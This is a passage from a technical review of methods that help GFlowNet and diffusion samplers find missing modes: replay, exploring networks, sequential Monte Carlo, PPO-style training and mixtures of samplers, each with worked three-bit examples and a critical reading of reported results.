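Most methods for fitting a sampler to a target can't switch data sources so freely. The reverse divergence, for example, is an average over the sampler's own paths. Estimating it from paths drawn from another distribution Q requires multiplying each path's contribution by an importance weight, P_F(path)/Q(path). With a fair first bit, a path through 1 would get a weight of 0.000002 and a path through 0 a weight of about 2. These weights return the expected gradient to its on-policy value of 0.000028, so the benefit of the fair bit is lost. On long paths the weight is a product of many ratios, which also makes the gradient very noisy.

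A balance loss is a squared error on each path, and the exact sampler has zero error on all of them. It therefore minimizes the average loss regardless of how often each path is drawn. Changing the behaviour distribution Q changes how much each error counts, but not which sampler has zero error on every path. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state this property for trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, provided that Q has full support, meaning that every path has some chance of being drawn. This also requires a network that can reach zero loss.

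Training only on known good objects, for example, violates full support. Suppose the training data for the three-bit target consist of 000 and 111. A policy that picks every bit with a fair coin gives each string a probability of 1/8, and with a learned Z of 80 the balance equation holds on both training paths, since 80/8 = 10. The loss is zero, but Z is almost four times too large and three quarters of the samples are bad strings. Training has to include bad objects as well, or nothing lowers their probability.

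The second condition fails if, for example, the network's input omits the bits already written, so that each position has one fixed probability of a 0. No such policy can write 000 half the time and 111 the other half, and the choice of training data determines which error remains. On-policy training, which uses the policy's own paths, converges to writing one digit about 99% of the time at every position. If that digit is 0, 97% of samples are 000 and about one in a million is 111, so one mode is effectively missing. Training on all eight strings in equal numbers converges to a 50% chance of a 0 at every position, so three in four samples are neither 000 nor 111.

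### Random steps, softened policies and replay

The simplest way to get full support is to replace some of the policy's choices with uniformly random ones. This changes the sampled paths but not the loss function. As the last section showed, it fails when a mode lies behind many unlikely choices. Uniform choices also make long paths unlikely when stopping is one of the options. On a HyperGrid with four dimensions and 20 cells per side, the peak in the far corner is at least 64 steps from the start. A policy that picks uniformly among four moves and stopping has at most a 1 in 1.6 million chance of taking 64 steps before it stops.

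Tempering instead raises the odds of every choice to a power below 1 when drawing training paths. This makes unlikely steps more common, by an amount that depends on the probabilities the network already gives them. With the square root, the collapsed three-bit policy begins with 1 once in a thousand paths instead of once in a million. But tempering also makes correct choices less likely. Within the branch that begins with 0, the share of paths that end in 000 falls from 97% to 80%, and on longer objects this loss compounds with every step. Malek and colleagues report that neither tempering nor random steps solved the problem on their chain of states.

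A replay buffer stores finished objects from earlier in training. To reuse one, the program samples a complete path backwards from it with P_B and computes the ordinary loss on that path. A mode that the policy sampled once therefore continues to supply training signal after the policy stops producing it. How often to replay each object is an open question. Common rules pick stored objects uniformly, by reward or by current loss.

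Choi and colleagues instead weight each path by R(x) · P_B(path)/P_F(path), with P_F computed when the object was drawn. Suppose a buffer holds a million paths from the collapsed three-bit policy, one of which leads to 111. Each ordinary path has a weight of 10.3, and the path to 111 has a weight of 10.3 million, as much as all the others combined. The buffer therefore replays 111 half the time, almost exactly its share of the target.

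It is risky for one sample to have half the weight, because the gradient then depends on a handful of objects. Choi and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. In this buffer, it is 4 out of a million. They raise all weights to a power below 1, chosen to keep the effective size above 5% of the actual number of samples. Here, that reduces the share of 111 from 50% to about 0.4%, which is still thousands of times its on-policy share.

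They compared rules for choosing what to replay on diffusion samplers, which are related to GFlowNets but work in continuous spaces, turning random noise into a sample over a fixed number of small steps. One target, ManyWell in 32 dimensions, is a product of 16 double-well distributions, so it has 65,536 modes. The upper bound on log Z was 252.4 without replay. It fell to 170.1 with uniform replay, 172.4 with replay by reward, 173.3 with replay by loss and 166.3 with replay by importance weight. On a mixture of 40 narrow Gaussians in 50 dimensions, every buffer made the sampler worse. The Sinkhorn distance, which measures how hard it is to move the sampler's output onto true samples, rose from 3,904 without replay to 4,285 with importance weights and to more than 5,000 with the other rules. A buffer can keep a mode in training once some path has reached it, but it can't find new modes.

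### Novelty bonuses, Thompson sampling and search

Intrinsic rewards, a technique from reinforcement learning, give the sampler a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Random network distillation is a common way to measure unfamiliarity. It trains one network to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network on the states visited so far. The prediction error is large on new states and shrinks with repeated visits. Pan and colleagues added such bonuses to GFlowNet training in 2023. But a GFlowNet's reward defines its target distribution, so a bonus added to the reward distorts what the sampler learns for as long as the bonus lasts.

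Thompson sampling, which Rector-Brooks and colleagues adapted to GFlowNets in 2023, does not change the reward. It keeps several versions of the policy, trained on different portions of the data, and generates each path with one version chosen at random. The paths are then used in the usual loss. The versions differ where data are scarce, and because one version chooses every step of a path, it can take ten unusual steps in a row without needing a separate random deviation at each step. But if all versions have been trained only on low rewards from some region, they will all avoid it.

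The local search method of Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) takes a finished object, undoes its last few construction steps with the backward policy, and rebuilds it with the forward policy. It keeps the new version if that version passes a test based on the reward. This improves the training data near objects already found, but how much a new object can differ from the old one depends on how many steps are undone. Undoing two bits of 000 leaves 0, which cannot be completed to 111. Undoing all three bits leaves the empty string, where the collapsed policy again chooses 1 once in a million attempts.

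Before each step, Monte Carlo tree search tries several continuations, scores the states they reach with the learned flows, and passes the scores back to the current state, so that steps leading to good continuations become more likely. If the search reaches finished objects, it can replace a wrong flow with actual rewards. It could check all eight strings of the three-bit target, but on a 120-bit target it has to score states near the root with the network's flow estimates, and the collapsed network's estimate for the lost branch is about a million times too low. The search also multiplies the number of network evaluations per path.

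### A second network that explores

If a bonus distorts the target, one can give it to a different network. Several methods train an explorer, itself a GFlowNet, alongside the main sampler. Both networks draw paths at every iteration. The main sampler trains on all of them with the true reward, which the off-policy property permits, while the explorer's reward favours whatever the main sampler has not yet learned. The methods differ mainly in that reward:

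```
Sibling-augmented:    ( R(x)^β1 + (novelty summed over the path)^β2 )^β3
Loss-guided:          R(x) + λ · (main sampler's loss on the path)
Adaptive Teachers:    R(x)^a · (ε + c · main sampler's loss), averaged in logs over paths to x
Divergent balance:    R(x)^β  if  Z · p(x) < α · R(x),  and 0 otherwise
```

In 2025, Madan and colleagues proposed sibling-augmented GFlowNets, which use random network distillation to measure novelty, and Kim, Choi and colleagues proposed Adaptive Teachers. In the Adaptive Teachers formula, the factor c is larger when the main sampler gives a path too little probability than when it gives too much, so the explorer favours undersampled objects over oversampled ones. The loss-guided GFlowNets of Malek and colleagues treat both errors alike, and add the loss to the reward instead of multiplying.

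Adding and multiplying produce rather different explorers. The table shows what each explorer would draw if it were perfectly trained while the main three-bit sampler was still collapsed. The table uses λ = 0.05, which brings the loss into the same range as the reward, as Malek and colleagues advise, with a = β = 1, α = 0.2 and ε close to zero.

| Explorer's reward | 000 | 111 | The three bad strings that begin with 1 |
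| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-guided | 17% | 33% | 49% |
| Adaptive Teachers | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Divergent balance | 0% | 97% | 3% |

Half of the loss-guided explorer's paths lead to low-reward strings, because the main sampler's loss is as high on 100 as on 111. These paths are still somewhat useful, since the main sampler has to learn low rewards too. But in a large space, low-reward objects with a high loss could vastly outnumber the high-reward ones.

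The method with divergent trajectory balance, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues call Adaptive Complementary Exploration, replaces the graded error with a threshold. It compares the reward with Z · p(x), the amount of reward the main sampler currently assigns to x. If that amount is at least α times the true reward, x counts as over-allocated and the explorer should never produce it. The ordinary loss can't express a target of zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The method therefore adds 1 inside the logarithm on over-allocated objects:

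```
loss = ( log [ Z_e · P_F(path) / ( R(x)^β · P_B(path) )  +  1 if x is over-allocated ] )²
```

Here Z_e, P_F and P_B belong to the explorer. The loss is ordinary trajectory balance on neglected objects. On over-allocated objects, it is zero only if the ratio is zero, so training makes the explorer less likely to sample them.

The method sets the mixture of training data using the explorer's Z_e, which estimates how much reward the main sampler is missing. The main sampler's paths get the weight Z/(Z + Z_e), and the explorer's paths get the rest. In the collapsed three-bit case both totals are 10.3, so each source supplies half the loss. As the main sampler recovers the lost branch, the strings in it pass the threshold, Z_e shrinks, and training returns to the main sampler's paths. With α = 0.2, a string passes the threshold when the main sampler assigns it a fifth of its reward. On-policy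 training has to close the remaining gap, which is reasonable here because the on-policy gradient is strong again by then. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the main sampler matches the target, and that Z_e vanishes if α is at most 1.

They object that the losses and novelty scores in the earlier methods are not on the same scale as rewards, so an explorer may return to regions the main sampler has already fitted well. If the explorer is guided by the product of reward and loss, a fitted region with a remaining loss of 0.2 and a thousand times the reward of a lost mode outweighs that mode, even if the mode's loss is 191. A loss-guided explorer would also keep getting a bonus indefinitely for the two graphs that the network in the last section cannot tell apart, because that loss can't be reduced. Divergent balance with α = 0.2 would ignore both graphs, since the main sampler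 assigns the higher-reward one a third of its due reward, which is more than α.

### What the exploring networks achieved

Malek and colleagues tested their method on HyperGrids with a trough reward of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest value in the 2021 experiments. The table converts their error figures to total variation distance, assuming the figures are average differences per cell.

| Grid | Modes | On-policy | Sibling-augmented | Loss-guided |
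| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Four dimensions, side 8 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Four dimensions, side 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A distance of 0.75 corresponds to finding one mode out of four, and 0.94 to finding one out of sixteen. On-policy training therefore seems to have stayed in the first corner it found, and adding either exploring network fixed this. The differences between the two explorers are within the spread of the runs, as are those between the loss-guided explorer and Adaptive Teachers, which Malek and colleagues compared on three two-dimensional grids. They found Adaptive Teachers more sensitive to its settings, with numerical failures on the largest grid. The two-network methods draw paths from both networks at each iteration, so for the same number of iterations they match the on-policy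 baseline in reward evaluations only if each network's batch is half the size of the on-policy batch.

The same researchers ran a harder test on bit strings that encode balanced parentheses, with 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. They drew 16,000 samples from each trained sampler and counted the distinct valid strings. At length 48, the loss-guided method produced 7,553, the sibling-augmented one 35 and on-policy training 54. The gap is too large to be noise, and it supports the argument that loss is a better guide than novelty when a network can generalize. A novelty bonus sends the explorer to every unfamiliar string, including those the main sampler already handles correctly.

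At length 24, however, on-policy training found 15,309 distinct strings and loss-guided training found only 7,770. Of the 208,012 valid strings of that length, 16,000 perfect samples would contain about 15,400 different ones, so the on-policy sampler was nearly perfect. The loss-guided counts stay just below 8,000 at every length from 24 up, which is about what 8,000 good samples would give. The two methods may therefore have drawn different numbers of samples, in which case their counts are not comparable. The on-policy entries for lengths 16 and 32 are also identical, which suggests that at least one is wrong.

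The third test was a posterior over causal graphs, the closest of the three to sampling scientific hypotheses. With 13 variables, there are about 10^31 possible graphs. The sampled graphs differed from the true one by an average of 64.2 edges with on-policy training, 63.3 with the sibling-augmented method and 63.0 with the loss-guided one, and the spread between runs was 3 to 4.5 edges. All three methods scored between 0.55 and 0.57 at telling real edges from absent ones, where guessing gives 0.5. None of them learned much about the graph, so the test can't show whether exploration helps on such posteriors.

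Dall'Antonia and colleagues compared divergent balance with Adaptive Teachers, sibling-augmented GFlowNets and random steps. They plotted most results against the number of paths drawn, which is a fairer comparison than plotting against iterations. Divergent balance came closest to the target distribution on a 16 × 16 grid and on two targets made from random walks, one of which was the two-ring target on which random steps had failed. On peptides of up to ten amino acids, a space of about 10^13 sequences, it found roughly ten times as many sequences with a predicted antimicrobial activity of at least 95%. This count accumulates over training, so it doesn't test the final sampler. They measured the full distribution only on small targets.

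### Sequential Monte Carlo as a source of paths

An explorer has to be trained before it is useful. Sequential Monte Carlo can produce better paths than the current policy straight away, by building many objects in parallel and reallocating effort between them. It starts a population of partial objects, called particles, and extends each by one step with a proposal distribution. It then multiplies each particle's weight by

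```
F(t) · P_B(s|t) / ( F(s) · P_F(t|s) )
```

for the step from s to t. When the weights become too uneven, the program resamples, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. With a perfect sampler this expression always equals 1, by detailed balance. With an imperfect one, particles gain weight where the policy gives too little probability.

Choi and colleagues use the learned policy as the proposal and the learned flows as F. They take the finished particles, draw backward paths from them and train the sampler on those paths, mixed with on-policy ones. The better sampler then makes a better proposal for the next round. They evaluate the trained network alone, without any Monte Carlo at sampling time. On the 40-Gaussian mixture in five dimensions, where the true log Z is 0, the averages over five runs were:

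| Training paths | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Sinkhorn distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler's own | −5.19 | 3,157 | 3,110 |
| With importance-weighted replay | −4.48 | 1,183 | 2,814 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | −10.56 | 30.1 | 331 |
| With both | −11.46 | 2.3 | 83 |

The upper bound here equals the forward divergence, and it fell from more than 3,000 to 2.3, while the lower bound worsened from −5.19 to −11.46. A sampler that fitted one of the 40 modes exactly and dropped the rest would have a lower bound of −3.69, so −11.46 means that many samples land where the target has very little density. The off-policy data improved coverage but reduced precision around each mode, which is the trade-off described above for networks that don't reach zero loss.

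The benefit also depends on the target. On a ten-dimensional funnel, which has one irregular region and no separate modes, sequential Monte Carlo alone raised the upper bound from 8.3 to 41.5. On the 50-dimensional Gaussian mixture, it was unstable without a buffer, but with one it reached a distance of 3,579, compared with 3,904 for on-policy training. On a 50-dimensional mixture of heavy-tailed distributions, it reached 2,018, but a well-tuned sequential Monte Carlo method with no learned sampler reached 1,477. Running five or more off-policy rounds per on-policy round also worsened results and could destabilize training.

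These comparisons use the same number of training epochs, but probably not the same number of reward evaluations. Choi and colleagues build the reward into the flows they learn for diffusion samplers, so their method evaluates it every four steps on a path of 64 or 128 steps. To compensate, they cut training from 30,000 epochs to 10,000 for the molecule alanine dipeptide, but they list no such cut for the synthetic targets.

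### Better training on the sampler's own paths

*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a sampler's failures often come from the loss, not from the training data as all of these methods assume. Its sampler trains on its own paths, with no explorer, and outperforms samplers trained with the standard balance losses on most of the paper's benchmarks.

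Their method rests on an equivalence between GFlowNet training and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which Tiapkin and colleagues established in 2024 for a fixed backward policy. In that kind of reinforcement learning, an agent earns rewards plus a bonus for making unpredictable choices. Let the agent build objects under these terms:

```
for the step s→t:       log P_B(s|t)
for finishing with x:   log R(x)
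bonus for randomness:   −log P_F(t|s) at every step
```

The total along a path is log[R(x) · P_B(path)/P_F(path)]. Its average over paths sampled from the policy is the lower bound from the last section, log Z minus the reverse divergence. Maximizing the agent's expected return therefore minimizes the reverse divergence, and the highest possible expected return is log Z. On the three-bit target, a policy that always generates 000 has an expected return of log 10, or 2.30. A policy that samples the first branch perfectly and never samples the second gets log 10.3, or 2.33. The exact sampler gets log 20.6, or 3.03.

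Under this correspondence, log F(s) is the highest return available from state s, and the balance losses are versions of known value-based algorithms. The equivalence also explains why PPO was slow in the 2021 GFlowNet paper. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues point out that the objective used there had neither the log P_B terms nor the required bonus for randomness, so its optimum was a policy that always builds the single best object.

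The corrected version draws a batch of paths and, at each step, compares the return from the rest of the path with a learned estimate of the average from that state. It raises the probability of steps that did better than the estimate and lowers the probability of the others. The estimate is only a baseline that reduces noise. Trajectory balance, by contrast, compares every path with a single learned Z, and training is inefficient while Z is wrong. The new method also takes several gradient steps on each batch. It ignores further gains from changing a step's probability once that probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was drawn, and it adds a correction, with a weight of exactly 1, for the policy's changing randomness. Removing either the limit or the correction had little effect with four passes over each batch, but with 16 or 32 passes, training either failed or stalled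 at a higher error.

The main comparisons are fair in the way that matters most here, because Zykova-Myzina and colleagues tuned every method, plotted error against the number of reward evaluations, and also ran versions in which the balance losses took several gradient steps per batch. On a HyperGrid with 160,000 cells and on two biochemical tasks small enough to enumerate, even one pass per batch matched or beat every balance loss. The largest gap was on molecules built atom by atom, where a path can have about 128 steps. Trajectory balance had a good lower bound on that task, but it appeared to have lost modes, based on its score on a held-out set of molecules.

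Their results on the Ising model, a 16 × 16 grid of magnetic spins that tend to align with their neighbours, are more even. At the lower of two temperatures, the target has two main modes, nearly all spins up and nearly all spins down. Trajectory balance and the new method both gave lower and upper bounds on log Z of about 310.47 and 310.5. The researchers also quote results for diffusion samplers that Carter and colleagues trained on the same target. With on-policy trajectory balance, those samplers had a lower bound of 309.79, about log 2 below the true value, as would be expected if they had missed half the target. A replay buffer raised the bound to 310.42. The diffusion samplers therefore needed off-policy data to cover both modes, while the researchers' own samplers did not, although the two sets of runs had different budgets and architectures.

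This evidence weakens the case for exploration on targets of moderate difficulty. A sampler that learns quickly and accurately from ordinary paths may reach distant modes before its policy has narrowed, and some failures that look like poor exploration may come from noisy gradients or a bad estimate of Z. But the experiments included no method with an exploring network or sequential Monte Carlo, so they don't show that better on-policy training can replace them. The ranking also depended on how hard the modes were to find. Raising the trough reward of the grid from 0.001 to 0.01 brought an older policy-gradient method that had lagged well behind much closer to the new one. The new method still follows the reverse divergence on its own paths, so it has no way to recover a mode that the policy has already lost.

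### Where the explorer's paths come from

An explorer also learns from sampled paths, mostly its own. The loss-guided reward for a path to a missing mode may be enormous, but it has no effect until one of the two networks samples such a path. Divergent balance has the same limit. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if the explorer and the main sampler have both collapsed onto the same set of objects, the expected gradient pushes the explorer out of that set. This gradient is log 2 times the gradient of the explorer's probability outside the set. For a three-bit explorer that generates a string starting with 1 once in a million samples, it is about 0.0000007, forty times weaker than the gradient that was already too small to bring the main sampler out of collapse. Leaving the set then depends on the explorer's occasional random steps, which have the usual limits of random exploration.

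Sequential Monte Carlo can multiply a promising particle, but only after the learned policy has proposed it. Replay, local search and tree search also start from the policy's samples or learned estimates. All these methods can increase a small probability of reaching a mode, and the experiments show that this is often enough. When the probability is around 10^−16, they cannot increase it usefully within any realistic compute budget.

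A search that does not depend on the learned policy can find modes that the policy misses. For alanine dipeptide, Choi and colleagues added a Markov chain method guided by physical forces. Every 500 epochs it ran 100 chains for 500 steps each, for a total of a million steps over 10,000 epochs. But the chains started from objects in the sampler's own buffer, and the researchers note that the quality of the result depended on that buffer. They checked the sampler against samples from long molecular simulations run at several temperatures in parallel, the kind of computation that an amortized sampler is supposed to make unnecessary. Such a search can still be worthwhile for one fixed target, because it is needed only during training and every later sample takes little computation. A network that must sample a different target for each query would need a new search for every training query whose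 modes its policy cannot already reach.

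## Several samplers that divide the target

A separate search for every target takes a lot of compute. It may take less to get paths to a missing mode from another sampler that was trained on the same target and happened to find that mode. If ten samplers each missed a given mode half the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would miss it in about one run in a thousand.

In practice, the failures are correlated because the samplers all start from the same empty object, tend to reach the same easy modes first, and then enter the same self-reinforcing loop. Several recent methods therefore give each sampler its own part of the target and treat the samplers as members of a mixture.

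### Why the mixture is correct

Suppose there are K members. For each object x, let f_k(x) be the share of its reward that goes to member k, with the K shares adding up to 1. Member k then has the target R(x) · f_k(x), and Z_k is the sum of that target over all objects. To draw a sample, pick a member with probability proportional to its Z_k and let it build an object. If every member samples its own target exactly, the probability of drawing x is

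```
p(x) = sum over k of  [ Z_k / (Z_1 + … + Z_K) ] · [ R(x) · f_k(x) / Z_k ]
     = R(x) · [ f_1(x) + … + f_K(x) ] / (Z_1 + … + Z_K)
     = R(x) / Z
```

The Z_k in each term cancels, and the shares add up to 1. Because the shares add up to 1, the totals Z_1 to Z_K also add up to Z. Trajectory balance already learns Z_k for each member, so the mixing weights need no extra training.

On the three-bit target, suppose member A covers the strings that begin with 0 and member B covers those that begin with 1. Each half has a total reward of 10.3, so the mixture picks A or B with equal probability. The collapsed policy from the earlier sections fails on the full target but would work almost perfectly as member A.

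The proof assumes that each member learns to sample its own part of the target correctly. If B has never drawn 111, its learned Z is only 0.3, and the mixture picks B as rarely as a single sampler trained on the same data would start a string with 1.

The proof also holds for useless divisions. If every share is 1/K, for example, each member still has to learn the whole target. Da Silva and colleagues point out that the training loss does not favour a real division over this one, so the method's design has to produce the division.

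### Fitting what earlier members left over

*Boosted GFlowNets* trains its members one after another. The first is an ordinary GFlowNet. After a set number of epochs, Dall'Antonia and colleagues freeze it and compute how much reward it already accounts for at each object, which is its learned Z times its probability of producing that object. The next member trains on the remainder. With E for these estimates, the loss is

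```
loss = ( log [ (E_new(path) + α · E_old(x)) / (R(x) − (1 − α) · E_old(x)) ] )²

E_new(path) = Z_new · P_F(path) / P_B(path)
E_old(x)    = sum over the frozen members of  Z · p(x)
```

With α = 0, the new member's estimate has to match the remaining reward, R(x) − E_old(x). With α = 1, the sum of its estimate and E_old(x) has to match R(x). The two versions have the same solution but different gradients. Where the frozen members place no mass, E_old(x) is zero and both versions reduce to ordinary trajectory balance.

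Suppose the frozen member is the collapsed three-bit policy. It accounts for almost all the reward of the strings that begin with 0 and almost none of the rest, so the new member's target is 111 and the three low-reward strings that also begin with 1. Setting α = 0 causes a numerical problem, however. The collapsed policy's best-fitting Z is slightly above 10.3, so its estimate for 000 is about 10.0001, which exceeds the string's reward. The leftover reward is then negative and has no logarithm. Dall'Antonia and colleagues raise α for such objects by just enough to keep the denominator positive.

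α also determines how strongly the loss pushes the new member away from fitted objects. For example, an untrained new member with a Z of 10 assigns 1.25 to 000. If the leftover reward at 000 is 0.001, the loss is about 51 with α = 0 and 0.014 with α = 1.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if the frozen members already match the target exactly, training drives the new member's Z to zero, so the mixture never samples from it. This guarantee does not cover frozen members that give an object too much probability. If a frozen member assigns 12 to an object with reward 10, no later member can remove the surplus, because members can only add to the mixture. Da Silva and colleagues list the absence of such surpluses among the method's assumptions.

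The first tests used random walks of 30 steps on a 31 × 31 grid. Each setting had 10,000 epochs in total, and every member started from the same random seed, so a new member could not find a new region just because its seed was different. The table shows results for training without random steps, with the reported errors converted to total variation distance.

| Target | One sampler | Two members | Three members |
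| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separate peaks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Two rings | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Two crescents | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A second member nearly solved the rings and the crescents, and a third made no difference beyond the spread between runs. On the eight peaks, each member seems to have found about one peak, since a sampler that perfectly covered one, two or three of eight equal peaks would have a distance of 0.875, 0.75 or 0.625. At that rate, a target with a thousand modes would need a thousand members in sequence. A single sampler with 30% of its steps random did about as well on the eight peaks, with a distance of 0.48 compared with 0.47 for the best boosted result at any setting.

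Dall'Antonia and colleagues also counted distinct peptides with a predicted antimicrobial activity of at least 94%, averaging over five runs. With 30% random steps, one sampler found about 5,000, while two members with α = 0 found about 60,000. With 10% random steps, the averages were 70,000 and 114,000, but the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. Two members with α = 1 found only 163 peptides at 30% random steps, far fewer than the single sampler, although the paper claims an advantage in every condition. The larger counts also can't come from the evaluation described in the paper, which draws 1,000 peptides every 50 epochs for 3,000 epochs, or about 60,000 in all. They may include training paths, in which case they don't measure the final mixture.

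The method is slow to scale because its members must train one after another rather than in parallel on separate machines. When an object has many construction paths, training each new member also requires backward paths from every frozen member.

### Learning the division during training

Two similarly titled papers from October 2026 divide the target differently. In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis and colleagues train all members in parallel and learn the division during training, whereas in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva and colleagues fix the division before training.

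Younis and colleagues add one small classifier network that takes a finished object and outputs K probabilities, the shares f_k(x), which add up to 1. The classifier trains on the members' own samples to predict which member produced each object. Each member trains with trajectory balance on R(x) · f_k(x), using the current classifier. At the start, the classifier's outputs are nearly equal, so all members have nearly the same target up to a constant. The division comes from chance differences in what they sample.

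Suppose two members have nearly collapsed on the three-bit target, so that only 1% of member A's paths and 0.1% of member B's begin with the bit 1. A well-trained classifier then gives A a 91% share of the strings that begin with 1, because A reaches them more often, and splits the other strings about evenly. Strings that begin with 1 therefore carry 65% of the reward in A's new target and 15% in B's, compared with 50% in both without the classifier.

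If the mixture of two equally weighted members already matches the target, the same calculation returns each member's current distribution, so their division of the target stays as it is, even if the members are identical. A learned division is therefore most useful before the mixture matches the target.

The classifier changes what A should learn but not what it samples, so A still draws only one path in a hundred from its new region. Younis and colleagues address this with an optional exchange of paths. After each batch of 1,024 paths, a member uses the classifier to identify which member each finished object most likely belongs to. It then sends up to 128 paths to the other members they belong to, starting with those least likely to be its own. The receiving member can train on these paths because balance losses work with paths from any source. In a group of 64, a member can then learn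 from paths in its region that the other 63 rarely sample.

The members otherwise share only the classifier's gradients, which keeps communication low. With 64 members, an iteration took 976 milliseconds, compared with 1,249 for data-parallel training, in which all the machines update copies of one policy. The exchange raised the 976 milliseconds to 1,477, which Younis and colleagues attribute to an unoptimized implementation.

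### Fixing the division in advance

da Silva and colleagues divide the objects into K sets, or strata, before training starts. Member k may only build objects in stratum k. The program enforces this with a mask, which blocks any step after which the stratum is out of reach.

One could split the three-bit target into a stratum of strings with at most one 1 and a stratum of strings with two or three 1s. The sampler for the second stratum may start with 0, but then has to write 1 twice. Because it can't produce 000, it can't collapse onto that string.

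The effect is larger on long paths. The paper gives the example of a stop-or-continue chain, like that of Malek and colleagues, with 256 states divided into three strata of roughly equal length. An untrained single policy that stops at each state with probability one half has a probability of about 10^−51 of reaching the last third. The member for the last third always reaches it because the mask forbids stopping earlier. The single sampler needed more than three times as many training steps to fit this target about as well.

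To apply the mask, the program must check whether a partial object can still lead into the stratum, and for some divisions this check is a hard problem. Suppose each component of an object has a whole-number weight, and a stratum contains the objects whose total weight is exactly 1,000. The empty object can lead into this stratum exactly when some selection of the weights adds up to 1,000. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and such a method could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time too. Da Silva and colleagues use this to prove that restricting a sampler to an arbitrary subset of objects is NP-complete in general.

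The difficulty arises before any reward enters the calculation. It also applies to the worst case. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate all the totals that remain reachable.

The strata avoid the problem by counting components instead of weighing them. Each stratum is defined by how many components from a chosen reference set an object contains. If a partial object contains n of them and could still gain up to m more, the final count can be anything from n to n + m, so the program only needs to check whether one of those values belongs to the stratum. For example, a 120-bit string with 40 bits written, 15 of them 1s, can end with 15 to 95 ones. It can still reach a stratum of strings with 80 to 100 ones, but not one that requires at least 96. Dividing objects by length works the same way.

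Younis and colleagues' classifier can describe more complicated regions because it imposes no mask. It only lowers the reward outside a member's region, so the member has to learn the region's location from samples. A mask keeps the member inside its region from the first path, but only works for regions that are simple to check.

All the members can share one network that takes the member's number as an extra input. At each training step, the program then picks a member with probability

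```
(1 − ε) · Z_k / (Z_1 + … + Z_K)  +  ε / K
```

The first term gives more training paths to strata that already have a large learned Z, so a stratum with an undiscovered mode gets few from it. The second term guarantees every stratum a minimum share, which is 3.3% of the training paths with ε = 0.1 and three members, however many unlikely choices a single policy would need to reach that stratum.

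In the experiments, a shared network with three strata reached the same accuracy as a single GFlowNet in less than half the iterations on sets of up to 64 items, and each step took nearly the same time. It was up to 1.6 times faster per step than Boosted GFlowNets and often converged faster. On a HyperGrid with four modes, dividing the cells by path length helped about as much as giving each mode its own stratum. On a target with four peaks, strata based on distance from the centre helped even though they did not separate the peaks. Users may therefore be able to choose a helpful division without knowing where the modes are.

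Changing the number of strata between 2 and 10 made no clear difference on one sequence task, but the number of strata did matter on random walks. da Silva and colleagues suggest three as a default. Training a separate network for each stratum gave a better fit on the random walks but took more total computation. All of these experiments ran on a laptop with three runs per setting, and none included the learned division of Younis and colleagues.

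### What more members achieved

Younis and colleagues tested whether the benefit grows with the number of members, which they varied from 2 to 64. They used ten-dimensional HyperGrids with six rewards. One was the original reward with peaks near the corners, one had a regular lattice of peaks, and one had isolated single-cell modes. In the other three, arithmetic rules determined where the modes lay.

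Every comparison used the same total of 262 million paths, on the assumption that scoring objects takes most of the computation. With 64 members, each therefore trained on only 4.1 million paths, or about 4,000 updates, compared with 128,000 updates each with two members. Younis and colleagues say the learned division settles within the first few thousand updates, so with 64 members it may still have been forming for much of the run.

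On most of the rewards, the mixtures found more modes as members were added, with or without the exchange. Independent samplers and data-parallel training generally found fewer. On two of the rule-based rewards, their mode counts fell by up to a factor of ten, while the mixture with exchange kept its coverage.

These gains depended on the training loss. With subtrajectory balance, independent samplers did almost as well with many members as with few. On one rule-based reward, they found 91 million modes with two members and 82 million with 64, and at 64 members all four methods were within 7% of each other. With detailed balance, exchange hurt performance. On the original reward with up to 16 members, the mixture with exchange found 17 to 51 modes, while the other methods found 95 to 229. The mixture therefore seems to help partly by correcting a weakness of trajectory balance when each sampler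 gets few updates.

The other test was the genomic design task described earlier, a plant-breeding problem based on a genetic map of wheat. An object is a genotype with 20 positions in ten pairs, and an optimum has the beneficial variant at exactly one position in each pair, which gives 1,024 optima. Data-parallel training found 20% of them, 64 independent samplers found 31%, and the 64-member mixture with exchange found 39%. Without exchange, the mixture matched the independent samplers, so the learned division helped on this task only when the members also traded paths.

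The wheat percentages are a poor measure of how hard the optima are to find. Twenty positions with two settings each give only about a million genotypes, so scoring them all would take less than half a percent of the budget. An untrained policy that chose uniformly among the permitted steps would produce each optimum about 67 times, on average, over 262 million paths, so training must have steered the samplers away from most of the optima. Some of this steering may be correct, because the reward penalizes genetic combinations that are unlikely to arise, and some optima may be rare even under the exact target.

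These counts are all cumulative, so they do not test the final mixture. Younis and colleagues tested a final mixture of four members on a smaller case, a ten-dimensional grid with seven cells per side and 1,024 modes. They drew a million samples from each member and compared the frequency of each mode with its exact probability. The divergence was about 0.01 for the individual members and 0.00015 for the mixture.

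These numbers look small partly because the modes hold only 0.7% of the target's probability. A sampler that put all of that 0.7% on a quarter of the modes would have a divergence of about 0.01, roughly the same as the individual members. The mixture's divergence of 0.00015 is close to what random variation alone would produce in four million samples, so the check supports the proof. But it covers only one case, in which the members together had found all the modes, and it does not show that the 64-member mixtures sample correctly on the harder rewards.

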